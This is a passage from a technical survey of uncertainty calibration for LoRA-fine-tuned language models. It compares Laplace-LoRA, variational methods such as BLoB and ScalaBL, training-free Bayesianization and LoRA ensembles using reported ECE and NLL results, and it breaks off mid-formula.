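Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B separately on ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA, BoolQ and two sizes of WinoGrande. The training sets range from several hundred to about 9,400 questions. Each model had rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices of every attention layer and on the output layer.

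They used the public validation sets as test sets, including the one for ARC-Challenge, where the noise floor of ECE can be nearly 6%.

The main comparison uses no held-out data for tuning and evaluates every method after 5,000 training steps of four examples each. This is about 18 passes over the ARC-Challenge training set but two over BoolQ. The ensemble averages three separately trained adapters. Accuracy and ECE are in percent.

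| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | ECE, ordinary | ECE, ensemble | ECE, Laplace | NLL, ordinary | NLL, ensemble | NLL, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande-small | 67.4 | 31.2 | 24.7 | 2.1 | 3.15 | 2.46 | 0.60 |
| ARC-Challenge | 66.3 | 31.0 | 21.9 | 7.4 | 3.28 | 2.32 | 0.88 |
| ARC-Easy | 84.7 | 13.4 | 9.9 | 5.4 | 1.26 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| WinoGrande-medium | 73.4 | 23.0 | 17.9 | 7.4 | 1.51 | 1.18 | 0.63 |
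| OpenBookQA | 78.7 | 16.1 | 13.3 | 6.4 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| BoolQ | 86.1 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

On the first five datasets, Laplace-LoRA reduced both ECE and NLL by much more than chance could explain, and its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning. The ensemble was slightly more accurate on every dataset but remained badly overconfident. Monte Carlo dropout, which averages ten runs with random parts of the adapter disabled, helped even less, with an ECE of 29.4% on WinoGrande-small. On BoolQ, where two passes over a larger dataset had caused little overconfidence, averaging the last three saved versions of one adapter gave the lowest ECE, 1.2%.

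The NLL of 3.15 on WinoGrande-small reflects extreme overconfidence. If the NLL was close to zero on the questions the model answered correctly, it averaged 9.7 on those it got wrong, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.00006 for the correct option. Assigning 0.5 to both options of every question would give an NLL of 0.693.

Giving every prediction the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy, is a harder baseline to beat. This constant would give an NLL of 0.63 on WinoGrande-small, slightly worse than Laplace-LoRA's 0.60, but 0.58 on WinoGrande-medium, better than Laplace-LoRA's 0.63. Much of the large drop in NLL therefore came from removing extreme probabilities, which a constant also does.

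Results on other models were less consistent. On Mistral-7B, Laplace-LoRA had the lowest NLL on every dataset, sometimes tied with another method. But on ARC-Easy it raised ECE from 8.5% to 21.6% while lowering NLL from 0.75 to 0.48. Its error rate was 10.6%, and overconfidence can't contribute more to ECE than the error rate, so at least half of that 21.6% came from underconfidence. Tuning the prior by marginal likelihood had probably made it too wide. NLL still improved because it penalises doubt about right answers much less than near-certainty in wrong ones.

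Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller RoBERTa-base on six text classification tasks. Laplace-LoRA improved on ordinary fine-tuning in all six, but it had the lowest ECE of the methods compared in only one. Either dropout or averaging saved versions of the model had a lower ECE in the other five. On CoLA, for example, ECE was 1.2% with dropout and 5.0% with Laplace-LoRA.

### Temperature scaling with a validation set

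In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues set aside 20% of each training set for validation. They picked the saved version with the highest validation accuracy, then used validation NLL to choose either a temperature or Laplace-LoRA's prior precision.

| Dataset | ECE, ordinary | ECE, temperature | ECE, Laplace | NLL, ordinary | NLL, temperature | NLL, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande-small | 30.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 2.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
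| ARC-Challenge | 26.1 | 4.6 | 7.5 | 1.64 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.9 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| WinoGrande-medium | 24.9 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 2.43 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| OpenBookQA | 9.8 | 7.2 | 3.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| BoolQ | 7.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Laplace-LoRA had a lower NLL than temperature scaling on all six datasets, but by no more than 0.05. On every dataset except OpenBookQA, temperature scaling alone achieved at least about 85% of Laplace-LoRA's improvement.

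The OpenBookQA results may overstate the difference. Across runs, the standard deviation of the ECE was 2.6 percentage points after temperature scaling, 1.0 before scaling and 0.4 for Laplace-LoRA. A single temperature fitted to about 1,000 validation answers should be more stable than that, so the search for it may have stopped too early in some runs.

On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than Laplace-LoRA (4.6% compared with 7.5%) but a higher NLL (0.90 compared with 0.86). With so few test questions, both ECE values are about what a calibrated model could get by chance, so they don't show which method is better calibrated. NLL also improves when the model is more accurate, or when it gives more probability to the correct option while choosing another one. Laplace-LoRA was 2 points more accurate here because averaging can change the chosen answer when there are more than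 two options. This may account for part of its lower NLL.

The NLL of 0.68 on WinoGrande-small is barely better than the 0.693 of a coin flip, even though accuracy is 67%. This is possible because an answer counts as correct whenever the right option gets more than half of the probability. At this accuracy, a model that gave all its answers a confidence of 0.54 would have an NLL of 0.67. One that gave them all a confidence of 0.80 would have an NLL of 0.68, because its wrong answers would add more to the loss. Both models would have an ECE of 13%, close to the reported 12.8%, so the published figures are not enough to tell whether the scaled model was underconfident, overconfident or a mixture of the two.

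A constant confidence of 0.67 would have given an NLL of 0.63, better than either temperature scaling or Laplace-LoRA. Temperature scaling can do worse than a constant when the size of the logit difference is only weakly related to whether the answer is right. Suppose the difference is nine times as large for half of the answers as for the other half, and both halves are 67% accurate. The best temperature then gives confidences of about 0.69 and 0.52 and an NLL of 0.66. A temperature high enough to prevent overconfidence where the differences are large brings the confidence close to one half where they are small. The validation set for WinoGrande-small also had little more than a hundred questions, so the fitted temperature may not have been the best one for the test set.

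Holding out data for validation leaves fewer examples for training. When trained on all the examples, without a validation set, Laplace-LoRA had a lower NLL than temperature scaling on four of the six datasets, including 0.60 compared with 0.68 on WinoGrande-small. Temperature scaling was better on ARC-Easy and WinoGrande-medium. The two experiments also stopped training at different points, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of holding out data.

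### How much the curvature matters

Some of the paper's other tests suggest that the overall width of the posterior matters more than its detailed shape. In one, Yang and colleagues replaced KFAC with a diagonal approximation, which ignores all correlations between weights. With λ chosen by marginal likelihood, this worked badly on some datasets, raising ECE on BoolQ from 4.0% to 17.0%. But with λ chosen on validation data, the diagonal version's NLL was within 0.01 of the KFAC version's on all six datasets.

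Last-layer Laplace, which treats only the output layer's adapter as uncertain, behaved similarly. On WinoGrande-medium, its ECE was 22.6% when the prior precision was tuned with the marginal likelihood and 3.8% when it was tuned on validation data, the latter being lower than the full method's 4.8%. Yang and colleagues found that in the full method almost all the uncertainty in the logits comes from earlier layers. When only the output layer can vary, tuning on validation data widens its posterior until the logits vary enough to improve NLL. They acknowledge that this posterior is very different from the one Bayesian reasoning would give. Tuned this way, the prior precision is a calibration setting fitted to held-out answers, much like a temperature.

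The detailed curvature is therefore most useful when there is no validation set, because the marginal likelihood depends on the curvature. Even then, covering more layers didn't always help. On ARC-Challenge, applying the method to only eight layers gave an ECE of 3.6%, compared with 7.4% for all layers, and the NLL was almost the same.

### Questions from other subjects

A separate temperature for each question should help most on unfamiliar questions, where a temperature fitted to familiar ones may be too low. Yang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on the science questions of OpenBookQA and evaluating them on ARC, a smaller change of subject, and on four groups of MMLU questions, a larger one. The table shows results with λ chosen by marginal likelihood. The paper's table repeats the WinoGrande-small results in the ensemble's OpenBookQA entries, so the OpenBookQA row here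 uses the values from the main comparison.

| Test questions | Accuracy, ordinary | ECE, ordinary | ECE, ensemble | ECE, Laplace | NLL, ordinary | NLL, ensemble | NLL, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 78.7 | 16.1 | 13.3 | 6.4 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| ARC-Challenge | 67.9 | 22.2 | 18.5 | 8.8 | 1.30 | 1.15 | 0.90 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.7 | 15.8 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 1.04 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
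| Computer science | 42.0 | 34.2 | 30.4 | 15.8 | 1.90 | 1.74 | 1.35 |
| Engineering | 41.2 | 38.4 | 31.7 | 25.5 | 2.19 | 1.95 | 1.58 |
| Law | 37.4 | 35.2 | 32.7 | 24.7 | 2.12 | 2.04 | 1.74 |
| Health | 48.3 | 34.2 | 31.0 | 17.9 | 2.09 | 1.95 | 1.50 |

Laplace-LoRA had the lowest ECE and NLL in every row, but it improved calibration least on engineering and law. It reduced ECE by 60% on OpenBookQA but by only 30% on law, to 24.7%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence on law questions was about 62%, compared with an accuracy of 37%. Assigning a probability of 0.25 to each of the four options would give an NLL of 1.39, lower than Laplace-LoRA's on engineering, law and health.

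One likely reason is that the posterior covers only the adapter. What the model learned about law is almost entirely in its original weights, which Laplace-LoRA treats as fixed. The method therefore represents uncertainty only about what the model learned from a few thousand science questions.

The comparison with temperature scaling used the models with a validation set, which were less overconfident to begin with. On law, ECE was 28.4% for ordinary fine-tuning, 22.7% for temperature scaling and 23.9% for Laplace-LoRA. Laplace-LoRA's NLL was 0.05 lower than temperature scaling's on OpenBookQA itself and on both computer science and engineering, but only 0.01 lower on health and 0.03 higher on law. Its advantage did not grow as the questions became less familiar.

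Last-layer Laplace did best on law, with an ECE of 15.7% and an NLL of 1.49, and had the lowest ECE on the other three MMLU groups. Unlike the other methods, both Laplace methods have a reported spread of exactly zero on all the new subjects, so their results there probably come from a single training run.

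## Variational and training-free Bayesian adapters

Laplace-LoRA estimates a posterior over an adapter's weights after fine-tuning. Variational methods learn the posterior during fine-tuning, so training takes uncertainty in the weights into account. BLoB (Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation) applied this approach to LoRA adapters in 2024, and most later methods change one part of it.

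### The variational objective

Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions in advance and searches it for the member q closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL[q(Δ) ‖ p(Δ | D)] = E[log q(Δ) − log p(Δ | D)]

where E is the average over adapters Δ drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The posterior is unknown, so nobody can compute this directly. But Bayes' rule gives p(Δ | D) = p(D | Δ) p(Δ) / p(D), and substituting it turns the divergence into F(q) + log p(D), with

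F(q) = −E[log p(D | Δ)] + KL[q(Δ) ‖ p(Δ)]

Since log p(D) does not depend on q, the q with the lowest F is also the closest to the posterior. The first part of F is the ordinary training loss, averaged over draws from q, which favours a q concentrated on weights that fit the data. The second part is q's distance from the prior p(Δ), which stops q from shrinking to a single point. Papers usually describe minimising F as maximising −F, the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

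The trade-off has a simple solution for a single weight. Let q be a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and let the prior be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The KL term is then

log(σ / s) + (m² + s²) / (2σ²) − ½

If the training loss is a parabola with curvature h, the noise adds hs²/2 to its average. The sum is lowest at

s² = 1 / (h + 1/σ²)

The Laplace approximation gives the same variance for this parabola, so its spread is also small where the data determine the weight well. On a real network the two methods differ, because variational training averages the actual loss over noisy weights while it is still updating the means. It can therefore move the means towards values where noise raises the loss only a little.

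### BLoB

BLoB treats only the adapter matrix A as random. Each entry of A has its own mean, stored in a matrix M, and its own spread, stored in a matrix Ω. The weights for one draw are

W = W₀ + B(M + Ω ∘ E)

where E is a matrix of standard normal noise and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. B remains a point estimate. Because it starts at zero, the noise initially has no effect. Making B random as well would disturb the outputs from the first step and double the number of spreads to store.

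Each training step draws the noise E, computes the loss with the resulting weights, adds the KL term and updates M, Ω and B by gradient descent. Because E is a separate input, the loss is a deterministic function of M and Ω once E is drawn. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to an entry of A, the gradient is g for that entry's mean and g times the noise for its spread. A spread therefore shrinks when its noise tends to raise the loss.

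In *BLoB*'s experiments, one random draw per training step was enough. The method randomly flips the signs of the noise for each example in a batch, so that the examples don't all share the same noise. It also represents each spread as the square of a learned parameter, which makes the spread adapt faster. An older variational method without these changes averaged 56.5% accuracy on WinoGrande-small, compared with 69.0% for ordinary fine-tuning.

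The balance between the two parts of F depends partly on tuning. BLoB reweights the KL term during training, and the width of the prior controls how much accuracy BLoB loses in exchange for better calibration.

At test time, BLoB averages the predictions of N draws. With N = 0, it uses only the means. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, with accuracy and ECE in percent.

| Method | WinoGrande-small: accuracy | ECE | NLL | ARC-Challenge: accuracy | ECE | NLL |
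|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.0 | 29.8 | 3.17 | 69.1 | 29.0 | 2.85 |
| BLoB, N = 0 | 70.9 | 20.6 | 0.91 | 70.8 | 20.6 | 1.19 |
| BLoB, N = 5 | 66.3 | 10.9 | 0.68 | 67.3 | 11.2 | 0.90 |
| BLoB, N = 10 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 0.63 | 68.8 | 9.6 | 0.78 |

Training with noise, before any averaging, accounts for 89% of the fall in NLL on WinoGrande-small and 80% on ARC-Challenge, but less than half of the fall in ECE. Noisy training apparently removes the most extreme probabilities, and averaging then lowers confidence more generally.

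### How averaging lowers confidence

A small example shows why averaging can affect two equally confident answers differently. Suppose a rank-1 adapter determines the logit difference between two options as

d = 3(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ describe the question and a₁ and a₂ are the entries of A. Both entries have a mean of 1. Many training questions depended on a₁, so its spread is 0.1, but few depended on a₂, so its spread is 1.

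An easy question has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and an uncertain one has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. With the mean weights, both have d = 3 and therefore a confidence of 0.95. The table gives the probability of the chosen option for four draws of the noise.

| Question | Noise −1.5 | Noise −0.5 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Uncertain | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

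Averaging leaves the easy question at 0.95 and lowers the uncertain one to 0.75. No single temperature could do this, because the two questions have the same logit difference.

### Distributions over fewer numbers

BLoB needs a spread for every entry of A, which adds about 1.6 million numbers to the 3.8 million in the adapters of Qwen2.5-7B. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models via Stochastic Variational Subspace*, reduced this to 912 with ScalaBL. It places a list s of r numbers between the two adapter matrices, where r is the rank, and makes only this list random:

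W = W₀ + B · diag(mean + spread × noise) · A

Here diag(...) is a matrix with the r numbers on its diagonal. A LoRA adapter is a sum of r simple components, and each number scales one of them. The noise can strengthen or weaken a component but can't change its direction. At rank 8, each adapted matrix has eight means and eight spreads.

ScalaBL came close to BLoB on all six standard tasks, although its distribution is far less flexible. It also ran on Qwen2.5-32B, where Laplace-LoRA ran out of memory on the researchers' 80-gigabyte GPU. But the larger model had less miscalibration to correct. On OpenBookQA, its ECE was 2.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, 2.5% with BLoB and 2.3% with ScalaBL.

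DALorRA, published in July 2026, switches components on and off instead of scaling them. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, write the adapter as

ΔW = Σⱼ zⱼ bⱼaⱼ

where bⱼ is a column of B, aⱼ is a row of A, and zⱼ is 1 with a learned probability and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent can't pass through a choice between 0 and 1, so training uses random fractions that are usually close to one or the other. The KL term keeps the learned probabilities near a common starting value.

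The method resembles Monte Carlo dropout, but it learns a separate rate for each component. Zhang and colleagues compared it with masking a fixed number of components at random. Random masking did worse even with the best number of masked components for each task, and that number varied between tasks.

They also tested written answers to TriviaQA questions, using agreement between answers from different draws as the measure of confidence. DALorRA had an ECE of 5.2% and an AUROC of 0.821, compared with 4.5% and 0.819 for BLoB. The difference in AUROC is smaller than the spread between runs, but DALorRA was more accurate (66.9% vs. 64.4%).

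### Adding noise to a finished adapter

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, add random noise to the A matrix of a finished adapter, with no variational training. They look for the largest amount of noise that keeps performance within a tolerance. In their main experiments, the tolerance is a relative change of at most 0.3% in NLL on 500 training examples.

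A single number σ controls the noise in every layer. Because B amplifies some directions more than others, the method first rewrites the adapter so that each row of A corresponds to one direction, with amplification dᵢ. It then gives the noise in that row a spread of σ / dᵢ, so that after multiplication by B the noise is equally large in every direction the adapter can reach. A binary search of at most five rounds finds σ.

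Shi and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to a form of variational inference if the loss curves upwards as noise increases. More noise raises the loss but brings q closer to a wide prior, so each tolerance corresponds to some weight on the KL term. The proof centres the prior on the trained weights, but a prior in the usual sense cannot depend on the training data. The result therefore justifies the search method better than it justifies any particular amount of noise.

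How well the method works depends heavily on the adapter it starts from, as these results for Llama-3.1-8B on WinoGrande-medium show.

| Starting adapter | ECE before (%) | ECE after (%) | NLL before | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 13.8 | 10.0 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 14.3 | 11.0 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Means learned by BLoB | 9.4 | 3.8 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

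The training-free method's search reduced ECE by 59% when applied to BLoB's means but by only 28% when applied to the ordinary adapter. The method's strongest published results therefore rely on variational training.

Two simpler kinds of noise gave similar results. One, which used the same spread for every entry of A, matched or beat the main version's NLL on four of the six tasks. As in the tests of Laplace-LoRA, the overall amount of noise seems to matter more than its detailed shape.

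### Noise that depends on the question

The distributions above are the same for every question, although their effect on the logits varies. In *C-LoRA* (2025), small neural networks compute the noise distribution from the input, so the adapter's own uncertainty can vary between questions. Zhang and colleagues found that this makes training take 2.7 to 3.8 times as long as with ordinary LoRA.

In C-LoRA's own results, averaged over six tasks, ECE was 6.3% when the method used only the mean of its distribution and 4.9% when it averaged ten draws. Applying temperature scaling to the mean prediction lowered ECE to 4.0% without any sampling. Combining temperature scaling with ten draws gave 4.8%.

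### A more flexible posterior

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, January 2026) makes both adapter matrices, A and B, random. It controls each one through a small random matrix U, which is 9 × 9 in the main experiments. Two learned matrices expand U to the size of A or B, and the method then adds a little more noise. A normalizing flow, which is a learned reversible function, produces U from normal noise, so U can follow a non-normal distribution.

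The method adds about 0.42 million parameters and increases training time by 23%. Removing the flow lowered accuracy on OpenBookQA from 81.6% to 79.0% and raised NLL from 0.49 to 0.58. ECE rose only from 5.7% to 5.8%, so measuring ECE alone would have missed almost the entire effect.

### Sampling only the last layer

Averaging ten draws of an adapter requires running the language model ten times. Zhang and colleagues found that BLoB took about ten times as long as ordinary LoRA to evaluate. Xiang, Li and Lu (April 2026), in *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters*, avoid this by keeping the adapters fixed and making only the final classification layer random. They run the model once to get a list of features φ for the question, then draw many versions of the last layer, which takes little computation.

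Each option c has a random weight vector with mean μ_c and covariance S_c, and its logit is the product of this vector with φ. Training needs no sampling either, because the difficult part of the average loss has an upper bound with an exact formula:

E[log Σ_c exp(z_c)] ≤ log Σ_c exp(μ_cᵀφ + ½ φᵀS_cφ)

Here z_c is the logit of option c. The approach works only if φ differs between familiar and unfamiliar questions. Xiang and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA updates tend to collapse into almost a single direction, which could make φ similar for different questions. They therefore use PoLAR, an adapter that keeps its directions orthogonal.

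An optional last step replaces the learned covariance with one from a Laplace approximation. This greatly reduced ECE on some tasks, from 8.2% to 3.9% on WinoGrande-small and from 8.8% to 3.8% on WinoGrande-medium.

Xiang and colleagues nevertheless credit most of the calibration to variational training. They argue that even without the Laplace step, their method is better calibrated on every dataset than ordinary training of the same adapters followed by a last-layer Laplace approximation. Their figures don't fully support this. The variational version had a higher ECE on BoolQ and WinoGrande-medium. On OpenBookQA, its ECE was lower (3.0% compared with 6.2%), but its NLL was slightly higher (0.41 compared with 0.39).

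### Reported results on shared tasks

The table lists the papers' own results on two of the standard tasks. Accuracy and ECE are in percent. "Training-free" stands for Training-Free Bayesianization, which Shi and colleagues applied to BLoB's means.

| Model and source | Method | Draws | WinoGrande-medium: accuracy | ECE | NLL | OpenBookQA: accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
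| Llama-2-7B, *BLoB* | Ordinary | None | 74.5 | 20.6 | 0.95 | 81.5 | 12.6 | 0.73 |
| | BLoB | 10 | 73.7 | 3.0 | 0.54 | 81.5 | 3.8 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2-7B, Lin and colleagues | Bayesian-LoRA | 4 | 74.3 | 3.0 | 0.62 | 81.6 | 5.7 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Samplawski and colleagues | Ordinary | None | 82.3 | 16.1 | 1.20 | 92.3 | 6.4 | 0.38 |
| | BLoB | 10 | 82.3 | 5.1 | 0.39 | 91.7 | 2.2 | 0.21 |
| | ScalaBL | 10 | 81.4 | 3.6 | 0.40 | 90.9 | 2.4 | 0.23 |
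| Llama-3.1-8B, Shi and colleagues | BLoB | 10 | 82.0 | 4.3 | 0.43 | 87.6 | 2.9 | 0.34 |
| | Training-free | 10 | 83.8 | 3.8 | 0.40 | 87.8 | 2.7 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues | Ordinary | None | 82.3 | 13.8 | 0.68 | 87.9 | 9.8 | 0.61 |
| | BLoB | 10 | 81.6 | 3.4 | 0.47 | 87.7 | 3.4 | 0.38 |
| | Training-free | 10 | 82.0 | 3.6 | 0.43 | 88.2 | 4.5 | 0.36 |
| | C-LoRA | 10 | 81.6 | 10.0 | 0.57 | 86.9 | 6.5 | 0.40 |
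| | DALorRA | 10 | 82.7 | 3.3 | 0.51 | 88.2 | 3.1 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Xiang and colleagues | Last layer, with Laplace step | Last layer only | 83.0 | 3.8 | 0.53 | 88.4 | 2.3 | 0.35 |

Every Bayesian method improved on ordinary fine-tuning of the same model, usually by far more than chance could explain. The Bayesian methods differ much less from each other, and ECE and NLL often rank them differently. In Zhang and colleagues' WinoGrande-medium results, DALorRA has the lowest ECE, followed by BLoB and the training-free method, but the order by NLL is the reverse. The three ECE values span only about a third of a percentage point, whereas two equally good methods can differ by 1.9 points by chance on a test set of this size. The NLL values range from 0.43 to 0.51, so they separate the methods more clearly.

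Results for the same method also vary between papers. For BLoB on Llama-3.1-8B, Shi and colleagues report an ECE of 2.9% on OpenBookQA, Zhang and colleagues report 3.4% and Xiang and colleagues report 5.3%. Their respective NLLs on WinoGrande-medium are 0.43, 0.47 and 0.60. These gaps are as large as those between competing methods, so ranking the methods requires running them under a single protocol, as Samplawski and colleagues later did in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*.

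Constant confidence is again hard to beat on WinoGrande. On the medium set, a constant confidence equal to DALorRA's accuracy would give an NLL of 0.46, lower than DALorRA's 0.51. The last-layer method also does worse than its constant, while ScalaBL and the training-free method do better than theirs. On WinoGrande-small, no method in the table beats its constant by more than about 0.01. On OpenBookQA, however, every method beats its constant by roughly 0.13 or more, even when the constant's remaining probability is spread evenly over the other options.

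The results on unfamiliar subjects are harder to interpret. Researchers usually fine-tune on OpenBookQA and test on college chemistry and physics questions from MMLU, which has only about 100 questions in each subject. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model can have a measured ECE of around 10% by chance. On physics, *BLoB* reports an ECE of 18.3% and an NLL of 1.46 for its own method, and 13.9% and 1.36 for Laplace-LoRA. Assigning equal probability to all four options gives an NLL of 1.39.

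### What an 84% reduction in ECE means

Lin and colleagues report that Bayesian-LoRA reduces ECE by up to 84% compared with ordinary fine-tuning without any correction. The 84% reduction was for Llama-2-7B on WinoGrande-small.

| Method | ECE (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.8 | 2.75 |
| Temperature scaling | 12.8 | 0.68 |
| BLoB, 10 draws | 9.4 | 0.63 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 7.8 | 0.66 |
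| Bayesian-LoRA, 4 draws | 4.9 | 0.79 |

Temperature scaling alone reduces ECE by 58%. Bayesian-LoRA's ECE is 62% lower than that of temperature scaling and 37% lower than that of Laplace-LoRA. These percentages depend as much on how overconfident the baseline model is as on how good the new method is.

Bayesian-LoRA has the worst NLL of the four corrected methods, at 0.79. This is higher than the 0.693 it would get by giving both options a probability of one half, although its accuracy is 71%. A few wrong answers given with near certainty could explain why its NLL is high while its ECE is low. If the model gave the correct option a probability of 0.0001 on 2% of the questions, those questions would add 0.18 to the NLL but at most 2 percentage points to the ECE.

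The comparison may also favour Bayesian-LoRA because Lin and colleagues trained it with label smoothing, which can greatly reduce overconfidence even without a Bayesian posterior. Their figures for ordinary fine-tuning, temperature scaling and Laplace-LoRA match those in the original Laplace-LoRA paper, and their figures for BLoB match those in *BLoB*. The baselines therefore probably did not use label smoothing, so it may account for part of the 84%.

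## Ensembles of fine-tuned language models

The Bayesian methods in the previous two sections average over adapters drawn from a fitted distribution. Ensemble methods train several models, or reuse parts of a single training run, and average their probabilities without fitting such a distribution.

### Four kinds of ensemble

A deep ensemble consists of networks trained separately on the same data, each with its own random starting weights and random ordering of the examples. Fine-tuning removes part of this variety because every member starts from the same pretrained weights.

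A LoRA ensemble trains several adapters on one shared base model. The members differ because each starts with different random values in the matrix A and is trained on the examples in a different order. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) found in *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* that, on one dataset, either source of randomness worked on its own, and the order of the examples contributed more. They used LLaMA-13B, an open 13-billion-parameter model from Meta. The model takes up 25 gigabytes and loads onto a GPU in about six seconds, while an adapter takes up 30 megabytes and loads in a tenth of a second.

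A checkpoint ensemble consists of models saved at several points in one training run. Snapshot ensembling is a version of this in which the learning rate rises and falls in cycles so that the run settles near several different solutions.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one set of weights. Dropout sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero during training, and developers normally switch it off afterwards. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and averages several predictions, each with different values set to zero.

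| Method | Training runs | Stored weights | Model runs per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | M | M full models | M |
| LoRA ensemble | M | One model and M adapters | M |
| Checkpoint ensemble | 1 | M saved versions | M |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | One model | M |

None of the four reduces the number of model runs at prediction time. *LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) compared 16 adapters on an image model with 16 full copies of that model. The adapters cut memory use at prediction time to about a ninth, but training took just as long.

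### In what sense an ensemble is Bayesian

Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, connect ensembles to the variational methods of the previous section. They take the approximate posterior q to be a sum of narrow peaks, one at each member's weights. The variational objective then splits into a separate loss for each member,

loss = −Σₙ log p(yₙ | xₙ, W₀ + BA) + (λ/2)‖BA‖²

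The penalty corresponds to a normal prior centred on the pretrained weights W₀, with variance 1/λ. Training each adapter separately with this penalty is therefore a form of variational inference.

Ensembles approximate the Bayesian posterior only crudely. No member's loss depends on the other members, so nothing makes their spread match that of the true posterior. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *JUCAL* that batch size, learning rate and weight decay affect how much the members disagree, and that practitioners usually choose these settings without considering disagreement.

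The other two methods, checkpoint ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, are cruder still. Checkpoints all come from one training run, so they may cover fewer solutions than separate runs. In Monte Carlo dropout, each pattern of zeros acts as a draw from a distribution over weights. Training determines the centre of this distribution, but its width depends on a dropout rate chosen in advance.

### Why averaging lowers confidence

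Let pₘ(k) be the probability that member m gives to option k. The ensemble's confidence is the highest of the averaged probabilities, and it obeys

maxₖ (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(k) ≤ (1/M) Σₘ maxₖ pₘ(k)

A member's probability for the option the ensemble predicts can't exceed that member's highest probability for any option. The ensemble's confidence therefore never exceeds the members' average confidence, and the two are equal only if every member gives its highest probability to the same option.

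Averaging the predictions of several fine-tuned models lowers confidence, and the resulting ensemble is usually at least as accurate as its members. Both effects reduce overconfidence, so averaging helps when the members are overconfident. If the members are already calibrated, averaging makes the ensemble underconfident.

For example, suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, each with two options. Each model gives every answer a confidence of 0.80 and gets 80 right, so both are perfectly calibrated. They agree on 80 questions, of which they get 70 right, and each is right on 10 of the other 20. Where they agree, the ensemble's averaged confidence is 0.80, but its accuracy is 87.5%. Where they disagree, the two options tie at 0.50, and choosing between them at random gets half right on average. The ensemble's overall accuracy is still 80%, but its mean confidence is 0.74.

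The table also shows what happens if both models give the same answers with a confidence of 0.95.

| Forecast | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model at 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.160 |
| Average of two at 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.456 | 0.142 |
| One model at 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.640 | 0.183 |
| Average of two at 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.474 | 0.142 |

Averaging reduces ECE for the overconfident pair but raises it for the calibrated pair. NLL and the Brier score improve in both cases because disagreement between the models shows which questions are doubtful. An ensemble's NLL and Brier score are never higher than the averages of its members' scores, but its ECE can be.

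The overconfident pair remains overconfident where the two models agree, with a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 87.5%. Averaging cannot correct errors that all members make with the same confidence, which is probably why the three-member ensemble on Llama-2-7B stayed so overconfident.

Mühlematter and colleagues saw averaging both raise and lower ECE in image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a single LoRA model had an ECE of 0.014. Averaging 16 of them raised ECE to 0.035, although accuracy rose from 79.6% to 82.5% and NLL fell from 0.671 to 0.587. The ensemble was underconfident, and temperature scaling removed nearly all of the calibration error. On photographs of skin lesions, where the models were overconfident, averaging lowered ECE from 0.085 to 0.037. They credit Rahaman and Thiery (2020) with observing that averaging underconfident models can worsen calibration, because accuracy rises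 faster than confidence.

### LLaMA-13B and Mistral-7B

The individual models in the first LoRA ensembles of large language models were very overconfident. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five adapters for LLaMA-13B on each of six multiple-choice datasets, for 20 epochs. Averaging the models' predictions usually improved both accuracy and ECE, and it helped much more than Monte Carlo dropout with the same number of model runs. Adding members, up to 20, helped less and less.

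But averaging did not stop NLL from growing during training. On MMLU's science and technology questions, with only 411 training examples, the ensemble had an accuracy of 41%, an ECE of 0.40 and an NLL of 4.04, far above the 1.39 that results from assigning equal probability to all four answers.

Very strong weight decay on the adapter matrix B did stop it. Each training step changes B according to

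B ← B − γ(g + λB)

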